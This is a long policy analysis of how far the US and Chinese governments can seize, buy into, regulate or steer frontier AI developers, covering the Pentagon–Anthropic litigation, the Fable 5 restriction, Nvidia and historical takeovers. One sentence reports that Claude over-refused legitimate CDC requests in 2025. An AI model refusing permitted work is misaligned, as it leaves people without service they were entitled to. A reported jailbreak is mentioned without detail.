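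Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. Courts usually measure this by what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking. Model weights would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be. The government does not have to pay in advance, but owners can sue afterwards, and the case might last years. Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because only Congress can pay for one.

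Regulating an AI developer costs the government far less than taking it over. A rule that delays a release or forbids a use could cost the developer billions, but courts seldom order the government to pay compensation unless a rule wipes out most of the property's value.

### Contracts, export controls and secrecy

The Pentagon can set conditions on what it buys, and in January 2026 it decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use" of a model. A developer that refuses loses the contract. The defence secretary can go further and exclude a company from sensitive military systems as a supply-chain risk, under a law that the law firm Jones Walker identifies as the basis for the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. He must first conclude that milder measures would not work, and must notify Congress. The law concerns adversaries who might use equipment to sabotage or spy, so it is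 poorly suited to a dispute over contract terms. Exclusion does not give the government access to a company's weights or staff, but it can frighten defence contractors away from its products, which hurts the company well beyond its military sales.

Export controls are the legal tool that comes closest to covering model weights. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export controlled items. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most capable unpublished models to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Another president could reinstate it. Export controls are much better suited to restricting the transfer of weights abroad than to restricting foreign customers' use of a model over the internet, and they give officials no general control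 over sales between Americans.

Under US export controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the employee is a permanent resident. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a control on training methods could determine who is allowed to work on the next model.

The government has limited power to keep private AI work secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret when a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security, but it has no such power over a developer that never applies for a patent. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons design data is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret no matter who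 produced it. Congress would have to pass a similar law before officials could classify a company's own model weights. Contracts are an easier route. A developer that builds a model for the government in a secure facility agrees to classification in the contract, and officials then choose which of its employees may enter the facility.

### What a stake would cost

The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies without asking Congress. It has acquired stakes in 41, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The biggest investment is roughly 10% of Intel for up to $8.9 billion, most of which came from subsidies that Congress had already approved for chipmaking. No comparable fund exists for AI developers. Majority ownership raises a further problem, because a 1945 law forbids agencies to acquire a corporation to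 act as an agency unless a statute specifically authorizes it.

Anthropic has had a public market price since November 2026, when it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). By the end of its first trading week it was worth $1.6 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026). A reasonable yardstick for a year of defence spending is the $1.072 trillion in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which Congress has not enacted (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

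| How the state gets in | Cost to the Treasury | In defence spending | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the whole company | $1.6 trillion | About 18 months | Full ownership |
| Buys half | $800 billion | About 9 months | Half the shares, and possibly less than half the votes |
| Accepts half as a donation | Nothing | None | The same, while shareholders lose $800 billion |
| Takes a golden share | Next to nothing | None | A veto over named decisions |

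The purchase prices are probably too low. Buyers who want control usually pay a premium, and with a 30% premium, half the company would cost $1.04 trillion, about a year of defence spending. The government also could not buy half on the stock market, because the November sale put only about 6% of the company's shares there. It would have to negotiate with founders, employees and early investors, two of whom hold stakes worth about $25 billion each. The entire $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for the DPA in fiscal 2027 would buy less than 2% of the company.

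A court setting compensation would also have to choose a valuation date. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the sale price, which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. By the next evening, the price of half the company had fallen by roughly $75 billion. The court would normally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plans, because otherwise officials could threaten a company and then buy it at a discount.

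Buying shares would leave the co-founders' voting majority in place, so the government could pay $800 billion and still be outvoted unless Congress overrode that majority by statute.

If a company donated shares to the government, its shareholders would bear the cost instead of the Treasury. A board that gave away half of a $1.6 trillion company would face lawsuits, and if officials had forced the gift, courts might treat it as a taking and order the government to pay for the shares. A voluntary gift of 5%, worth $80 billion, seems much more plausible. It would give the government dividends but little control, and Congress would have to pass a law before the government could pay those dividends out to citizens.

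A golden share is far cheaper for both sides, but the company has to agree to it. Washington got its golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the firm, a purchase the president could have blocked. Anthropic isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer, so officials would need other leverage, such as contracts or export licences. Depending on its terms, the share could let the state block a merger, a transfer of weights abroad or even a release, but it would not let the state order the company to train a model or change a model specification. Those vetoes could be enough for a government mainly worried about what a developer might do.

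### Objections to taking over

None of these means can make researchers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. Military conscription is an exception, but the authority to draft people expired in 1973 and only Congress can restore it. California, where most frontier developers are based, also refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Paying full price for a frontier AI company could make it harder to keep its researchers. Employees who own shares would receive a lot of money and lose a financial reason to stay, though if the state paid too little they would leave with a grievance. The state would keep the weights and the data centres, but developers replace their best models every few months, and much of Anthropic's $1.6 trillion valuation reflects models it has not built yet. Some researchers would stay anyway, out of patriotism or because the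 state had the most chips. Controlling computing power therefore looks better than controlling a company, since researchers who leave can't build a rival without it.

Many objections are about ownership itself. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. It argues that broad taxes or general regulation would address the same concerns with less risk. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. This conflict of interest would be more serious in AI than in steel, because the government would also be testing its own company's models for danger.

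The First Amendment might protect AI models, but the extent of that protection is unsettled. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, forcing a developer to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance would compel the developer to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this extends. The argument is strongest against forced retraining and much weaker against a purchase of shares or an order for computing capacity, which don't require the company to express anything.

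### What could be used in a crisis

The table gives rough speeds, assuming that Congress keeps the DPA in force.

| Means | Who can use it | What it reaches | New act of Congress? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | President, Commerce, Pentagon | Existing products and computing capacity | No | Hours to weeks |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | President, Commerce | Chips, data centres, perhaps terms of use | No, but open to challenge | Weeks |
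| Demands for information | President, Commerce | Facts about training and tests | No | Weeks |
| Contract terms and exclusion | Pentagon | Products for the military | No | Days to weeks |
| Export controls | Commerce | Chips and weights going abroad, some foreign staff | No | Days |
| Classification | Agencies with contracts | Work done for the government, and the staff on it | No | Months |
| Minority stake or golden share | President and departments, if the company agrees | Votes or vetoes | Disputed | Weeks to months |
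| Requisition or majority ownership | President, once authorized | Weights, data centres and the company, but not its staff | Yes | At least weeks |

The Commerce Department can impose an export control by writing to a single company, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Companies normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, but in an emergency officials can demand an answer within six hours.

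Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In 2008 it took two weeks to pass the Treasury's $700 billion bank rescue, a sum that would almost buy half of Anthropic today. But in January Democrats will take control of Congress while a Republican remains president, and they already plan to investigate the administration's shareholdings. They seem unlikely to give this president the power to requisition an AI company unless an emergency is bad enough to override their distrust.

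Courts can also act within days. Rozenshtein expects a developer that received a DPA order to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. But Truman held the steel mills for most of eight weeks before the Supreme Court made him give them back. Model weights would be harder to return, because officials could copy them in the meantime, and a judge who ordered the copies deleted could hardly be sure that none remained.

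Officials may not need to issue an order, because a company facing an uncertain lawsuit, a possible criminal penalty and the loss of its government contracts may decide to settle. Rozenshtein suspects that the legal uncertainty is part of the threat's appeal to officials. A settlement produces no court ruling, so the next company to be threatened would face the same uncertainty about its rights.

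## How far have the United States and China already gone?

Neither government has taken over a frontier developer. American officials have relied on threats, exclusion from contracts and the president's personal influence, and they have won access to models more often than control over them. Chinese officials have gone further, with less public conflict. Developers there need approval before they release a model to the public, and approval depends partly on how the model handles political topics.

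### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented American case concerns two limits in Anthropic's terms for military users, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both limits applied throughout, and the Pentagon did not identify any supply-chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026.

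In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without anticipating what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see what the military typed into the model.

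Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats conflict, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. At the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest the model was unsafe.

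Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access within hours. By then the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat, according to Lawfare, which covers national security law. As a result, the courts never ruled on whether that act can force a developer to change its terms.

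Officials still wanted the technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case for the designation, emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed it that they were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The press reported at about that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

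Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws. One, known as section 3252, covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

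The two courts initially ruled in opposite ways. Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and suspended the measures challenged in her court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It thought having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war would be worse than a limited financial harm to one company.

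In her final ruling on August 27, Lin sided with Anthropic on most points. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violates the Fifth. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, and later claimed only that it might sabotage a future update. It never rebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Lin ruled that no law lets a defence secretary order contractors to stop all business with a company. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and she held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers.

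The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges accepted that the company may have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They saw no conflict with Lin's reading of section 3252, because the 2018 act does not require a bad motive.

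The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit concluded that they acted over a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Both accounts are probably partly right. A disagreement over a contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for payroll.

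The Pentagon had reason to worry about relying on a supplier that could restrict military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that commanders would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Officials could also point to 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This worry is a reason to buy from another company, a switch Amodei had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to declare Anthropic a security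 threat.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could reach well beyond the two limits. Lin treated those limits as purely contractual, but the D.C. Circuit relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so officials could plausibly exclude any of them on the same grounds. The National Law Review notes that the ruling might also cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now punish any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

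Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On October 20, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that the decision came first and the reasons afterwards, and that developers would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded. The government opposed the rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three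 major cases since 2018.

For now, neither side has what it wanted in January. Anthropic has kept both limits, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude. The scope of the contractor ban is unclear. The National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract, and it expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. That could partly restore the boycott that Lin struck down.

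The dispute has not ruined Anthropic. The company told Lin that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. But her first ruling suspended most of them after four weeks, and by September the D.C. Circuit could cite a reported valuation above $900 billion. A smaller developer might not have survived those four weeks or been able to pay for two lawsuits.

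The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the others had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's refusal mainly determined which company's model the military would use, and did not stop it from using frontier AI.

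### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

Outside the military, officials mostly wanted to see new models before the public did. The White House withdrew a draft executive order on early access in late May and issued a slightly modified version in June. Developers can lawfully decline to take part. Those who volunteer for the 30 days of early access get a promise of confidentiality, and officials test their models on classified benchmarks.

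In practice, AI companies may find it difficult to decline government involvement before a launch. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before a major launch. The government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In spring the Commerce Department posted a web page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined them, but soon took it down. The administration had apparently not decided how public to make its involvement.

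The restriction on Fable 5 tested the arrangement almost immediately. Anthropic had judged Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, ready for release. Officials directed a restriction on access because they believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials did not supply evidence or details, and that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

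The warning reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, the cloud company. A cloud provider can see things about a model's use that neither the government nor the public can, and it can stop hosting the model. The Cairo Review suggests that such companies could become something like regulators of frontier AI. If so, officials who want to stop a release may find it easier to influence two or three cloud companies than to influence the developer. But cloud companies have their own commercial interests. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also competes with Anthropic, so Amazon's warnings deserve some scrutiny.

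In the Fable 5 case, officials obtained a temporary restriction on a finished model without a licensing law. It is hard to tell whether they used this power well because the details remain classified or disputed. If the jailbreak was serious, the episode shows that the government can act quickly without new powers. If it was minor, a few officials and a cloud company held up a product that many people were entitled to use, for reasons nobody outside could check.

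Tighter control over releases could also leave American officials with less influence over which models the rest of the world uses. The restriction showed foreign customers that Washington could interrupt their access to an American model at short notice. The Cairo Review argues that this makes Chinese models with published weights more attractive, even where they are less capable, because a customer who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

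In early June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading developers, but the government has so far not acted on the idea or used it to claim a say over models.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump hosted executives of the leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to effectively police themselves. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

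The accord acquired deadlines on December 3, when members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to the following:

- By December 31, 2026, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
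- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These are useful commitments, and the first deadline is only four weeks after the meeting. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and their boards will judge whether they have complied. None of the milestones lets officials stop a training run, delay a release or change a model specification. Amodei had asked Congress to give the government power to block training and releases, so at least one developer had sought more state control on this point than the government was willing to take.

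The accord's main value to officials might be the regular meetings. The companies and the task force used the December meeting to repeat the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography were not an immediate, widespread threat. That view may well be correct, but the meeting shows how a voluntary forum can become a place where the government and the companies agree on what to tell the public.

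The task force's membership is better evidence of the administration's priorities than the accord is. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Emil Michael, the official who described Anthropic as hostile in March, is also a member and now helps coordinate federal AI policy towards the company. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

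The force has no legal power of its own to stop a model. But its members run agencies that have leverage over companies, including contracts, investigations and access to intelligence, and a company would have to consider that before ignoring a request from the group. Trump created the force with a social media post, so he can change its members or abolish it just as easily.

The November midterm elections will probably affect scrutiny of these arrangements more than the arrangements themselves. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and call members of the task force to testify. But Democrats would need two thirds of both chambers to override Trump's veto, so a law authorizing or forbidding a takeover looks unlikely before 2029 without his agreement. The White House can still press AI companies by phone without new legislation.

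### Who runs Nvidia

Trump's clearest win was at Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for the leading models but does not train them. Co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of links to Beijing's spy agencies. The following week Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to bring him back. Huang had offered to return, and the board had refused, according to Okezone's *NVIDIA Tunjuk Kembali Jensen Huang Sebagai CEO* (2026).

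Trump then publicly urged Nvidia to rehire Huang. Three days later, on November 23, the same board voted unanimously to rehire him. Nvidia said senior government officials had satisfied the directors that Huang posed no risk to national security, but it did not name the officials or disclose what they had said. Trump told CNBC that he had talked to the board and convinced it, according to Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia*.

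Huang's return is limited evidence of presidential power, because Nvidia's directors had watched the share price collapse and had strong reasons of their own to reconsider. The shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned, adding about $950 billion to the company's value, and employees packed the headquarters to cheer him. Trump may have given the directors an excuse to do something that most shareholders evidently wanted. A president who demanded a chief executive whom shareholders disliked would have a much harder time.

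Even so, only the government could tell the board whether someone close to its chief executive worked for a foreign intelligence service. When officials told the directors that Huang was not a security risk, they removed the main objection to his return, and they could have made his return impossible by saying the opposite. Trump also announced that the attorney general had found no evidence of illegal conduct by Huang, while telling Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into compliance with export controls, according to Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump după ce Jensen Huang a fost repus*. Nvidia's sales in China depend on those controls, so the board was dealing with a president who could greatly help or harm the company.

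The president may also have had a personal interest. His financial disclosures indicate that he could have held up to 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September, which would have gained him as much as $15 million in one day. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties objected to Huang's return, and that a governance professor said the board should restrain a chief executive it considers too influential. Huang owns only about 3.6% of Nvidia and has no special voting shares, so the board faced fewer formal obstacles to keeping him out than Anthropic's board would face with its founders, but it gave way within days.

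A company's owners normally have the right to choose its chief executive through the board. In this case, the White House influenced that choice at one of the world's most valuable companies without owning a controlling share. The ladder of state control places this kind of power on the top rung, along with ownership, but the administration did not need the forms of control on the lower rungs to use it.

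### How China steers

China's government can use routine procedures to get much of what Washington sought from Anthropic. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must also complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the developer assembles at least 2,000 test questions, many of them politically sensitive, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The state therefore influences a model's behaviour before the public can use it.

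The Communist Party also exerts control from inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three full members, which includes nearly every large technology company. Officials can pass instructions through these organizations without publishing an order that anyone could challenge. The state sometimes also takes a golden share, a small stake that carries special control rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the AI developer that owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

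The Chinese state also gains influence over developers by supplying computing power, which they want. The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing centres, support open-source projects and buy AI for their own operations. The current five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing capacity, and national systems to monitor and distribute that capacity. A private developer that uses state computing power and sells to state-owned firms has a strong reason to keep officials happy. American export controls make developers more dependent on the state by limiting how many advanced chips they can buy for themselves.

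State steering does not always work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap models had alarmed American investors that January, to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training kept failing. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and planned to use Huawei's to run the finished model. The state got part of what it wanted but delayed the release of a model from one of its best developers. DeepSeek presumably knew the request was risky, but it complied and changed course only when the technology failed.

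The risk of falling behind helps to explain why Beijing has not taken over China's leading AI developers. They compete for a small group of elite engineers, many of whom have studied or worked abroad and could do so again. The companies also rely on quick product cycles, research that circulates internationally, and foreign programmers who build on their published models. A developer that reported to a ministry might get more chips and still fall behind. Chinese policy documents repeatedly promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials take this risk seriously. A 2025 law on promoting the private economy reaffirms the place of private companies in the socialist market economy.

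The Cairo Review argues that China's main risk is gradual over-steering, in which each new requirement seems reasonable but together they drive away the people and habits that made the companies successful. In the United States, it argues, the risk is that officials leave developers largely alone until a crisis, then hurriedly intervene with powers they have not thought through. The Fable 5 episode already looks like a small example of this.

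The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are as deeply involved with their military as Anthropic and OpenAI are with America's, which also qualifies the contrast between a militarized China and a commercial America. The evidence is limited because the Chinese military publishes little about its suppliers and could download openly published models without involving their makers. Still, the only public record of a frontier developer placing engineers inside an intelligence agency comes from the United States.

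### What officials have gained

Officials can gain access to a model, control over its release, or control over its values, meaning what it will and won't do. These matter to different degrees for lock-in. Early access lets the state find a model's dangers and use it before others do, whereas control over values could shape how AI systems behave long after those officials have left office.

| Case | What officials wanted | Who prevailed | What officials gained |
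|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Claude for every lawful use | Neither side fully | The right to exclude Claude, but no control over its values |
| June executive order | A look at models before release | Both sides | Access, when a company agrees |
| Fable 5 | Restricted access after a reported jailbreak | Officials, temporarily | Control over one release |
| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Mostly the companies | Promises and regular meetings |
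| Nvidia | Huang's return | Trump | Influence over who runs the company |
| Chinese registration | Politically acceptable models | The state | Control over release and over political content |
| DeepSeek's chips | Training on Huawei hardware | Neither side fully | Influence over hardware, within technical limits |

By law, the United States is still on the second rung of the ladder, pre-release review, and only with the companies' consent. In practice, officials have gone further in particular cases. They reached the third rung when they blocked access to Fable 5, and the fourth with the versions of Claude that Anthropic has built for national security users since 2025. At Nvidia, Trump exercised some of the influence that normally comes with the fifth. Officials skipped steps whenever a particular company or crisis gave them a reason to, as one would expect if the ladder is a menu of options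 rather than a fixed sequence.

China is firmly on the third rung for public models, and its golden shares in some companies reach the fifth. The government already has some control over models' values, but mostly over what they may express on political subjects. That is narrower than deciding whom a model obeys or what goals it pursues, and nothing in the registration rules shows that Beijing has begun to dictate those things. But since it can already make developers test for political acceptability, it would find it fairly easy to make them test for loyalty too.

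American officials have not gained comparable control over any developer's values. The D.C. Circuit's ruling brings them closest, because a developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason not to train its models with restrictions the Pentagon might dislike. The effect would be hard to see, since a company would have no reason to announce that it had left out a safeguard.

American control is also less settled than Chinese control. Much of it depends on voluntary promises, Trump's personal relationships and a court ruling that the full D.C. Circuit may reverse. Few of the methods depend on a law that Congress would have to change, so a new president could drop most of them within weeks or use them much more aggressively. Chinese developers face standing rules and party structures that would probably survive a change of leader.

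## Who kept control after earlier state takeovers?

American history only partly supports two assumptions often made in arguments about nationalizing AI, that the state makes the decisions once it owns a company and that state control ends when the emergency does. The government has run an industry it did not own, owned most of a company and largely left it alone, and kept control of nuclear weapons for more than eighty years.

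| Case | Dates | Means | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1917 to 1920 | Presidential order under a wartime law | Congress returned them to their owners |
| Nuclear weapons | Since 1942 | An army project, then a state monopoly under a 1946 law | It has not ended |
| Steel mills | April to June 1952 | Presidential order without a statute | The Supreme Court returned them |
| COMSAT and Intelsat | 1962 to 2001 | A private company with a public role, in an international partnership | Privatization |
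| General Motors | 2009 to 2013 | Purchase out of bankruptcy | The Treasury sold its shares |

Most of these takeovers began in a war or a financial crisis, so they are a better guide to an emergency takeover of AI than to a gradual one.

### Railroads and steel mills

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, after wartime freight jammed the eastern lines. The owners kept their shares and received a yearly payment based on their income from the previous three years. William McAdoo, Wilson's Treasury secretary and son-in-law, took over management. He raised wages and freight rates, cut duplicate passenger trains and made competing lines share terminals. In May 1918 he removed the railroad presidents from operations and put a federal manager in charge of each line, though he chose many of these managers from the railroads' own executives.

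Congress had promised to return the railroads within 21 months of peace. McAdoo asked to keep them for five years, and the unions wanted the government to buy them outright. Congress refused both, and the owners got their lines back on March 1, 1920. But the law that returned them left the government with much more control over the business than it had before the war, because it gave the federal regulator new powers to set minimum rates and approve mergers and share issues.

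Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 changed much less. His commerce secretary appointed the companies' own presidents to manage the mills for the government, and they went on selling steel in the companies' names. The secretary's one big decision was whether to impose a wage rise that the companies opposed, and the Supreme Court barred him from doing so while it considered the case. After the companies got their mills back, the workers went on strike for 53 days and won a rise. The companies won a larger price increase than officials had first offered.

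The railroad and steel seizures both depended on the industries' managers. McAdoo could overrule the railroad managers because he had a statute, a budget and enough time to build his own organization. A president who seized an AI developer without Congress would start without these advantages, as Truman did, and would need the developer's staff more than Truman needed steel executives.

### General Motors

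The US Treasury put roughly $50 billion into General Motors and owned about 61% of the new company when it came out of bankruptcy in July 2009. President Obama promised that the government would leave daily decisions to the managers and vote its shares only on matters such as the choice of directors.

Obama's officials had already made some of GM's biggest decisions. In March 2009, when the government was still only a lender, they forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and demanded a harsher restructuring plan. They then chose most of the new board. After that they mostly kept Obama's promise to leave most decisions to the company. That November the board cancelled the sale of Opel, GM's European arm, although the German government had spent months arranging it, and the White House said it had played no part.

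A Treasury official did limit the pay of the top executives, and members of Congress interfered more than the administration, although they had no shares to vote. When GM tried to drop more than a thousand dealers, Congress gave the dealers the right to arbitration, and GM offered to take back over 600 of them.

The Treasury cut its stake in General Motors to about a third in November 2010 and sold its last shares in December 2013, losing more than $10 billion overall. Officials accepted the loss because they wanted to end government ownership. That also explains much of why they stayed out of management, since their original 61% stake did not require them to. An administration that considered a company vital to national security could use the same voting power to intervene in management.

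### COMSAT and Intelsat

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to build a global satellite network, over a filibuster by senators who wanted public ownership. When COMSAT sold shares in 1964, telephone and telegraph companies took half of them, and AT&T alone held 29%. AT&T was also COMSAT's main customer and owned undersea cables that competed with it. The president appointed only three of the 15 directors, so the state influenced COMSAT mainly through regulation and diplomacy.

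The diplomacy produced Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in August 1964 to own the satellites jointly. COMSAT held 61% and managed the system. Important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone.

The founders had agreed to renegotiate these interim terms. Other members wanted more influence and more of the manufacturing contracts. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. By the end of the 1970s an international staff had replaced COMSAT as manager, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

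Forethought concludes that the United States and its allies gained more from Intelsat than they would have if the Americans had acted alone. But American dominance lasted less than a decade, largely because the founding agreement provided for renegotiation. This probably makes Intelsat more attractive to people who fear lock-in than to a government that wants to keep control of AGI. The AGI proposal modelled on Intelsat also has an end date.

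### The atomic monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of lasting state control. The army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and owned the plants, but companies and universities operated them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Contractors made some very important decisions. DuPont's engineers gave the first Hanford reactor about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought it needed. When a by-product of fission unexpectedly shut the reactor down, fuel in the extra channels allowed it to reach full power.

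Officials decided how the atomic bombs would be used. In July 1945 the army received an order to drop them on Japan as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no further decision by Truman. The day after that attack, he ordered that no third bomb be dropped without his permission. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that people often cite the act as the legal basis for the president's launch authority, although it has no rule on the use of nuclear weapons. The act lets the president direct the delivery of weapons to the armed forces, but his sole authority over their use grew out of practice.

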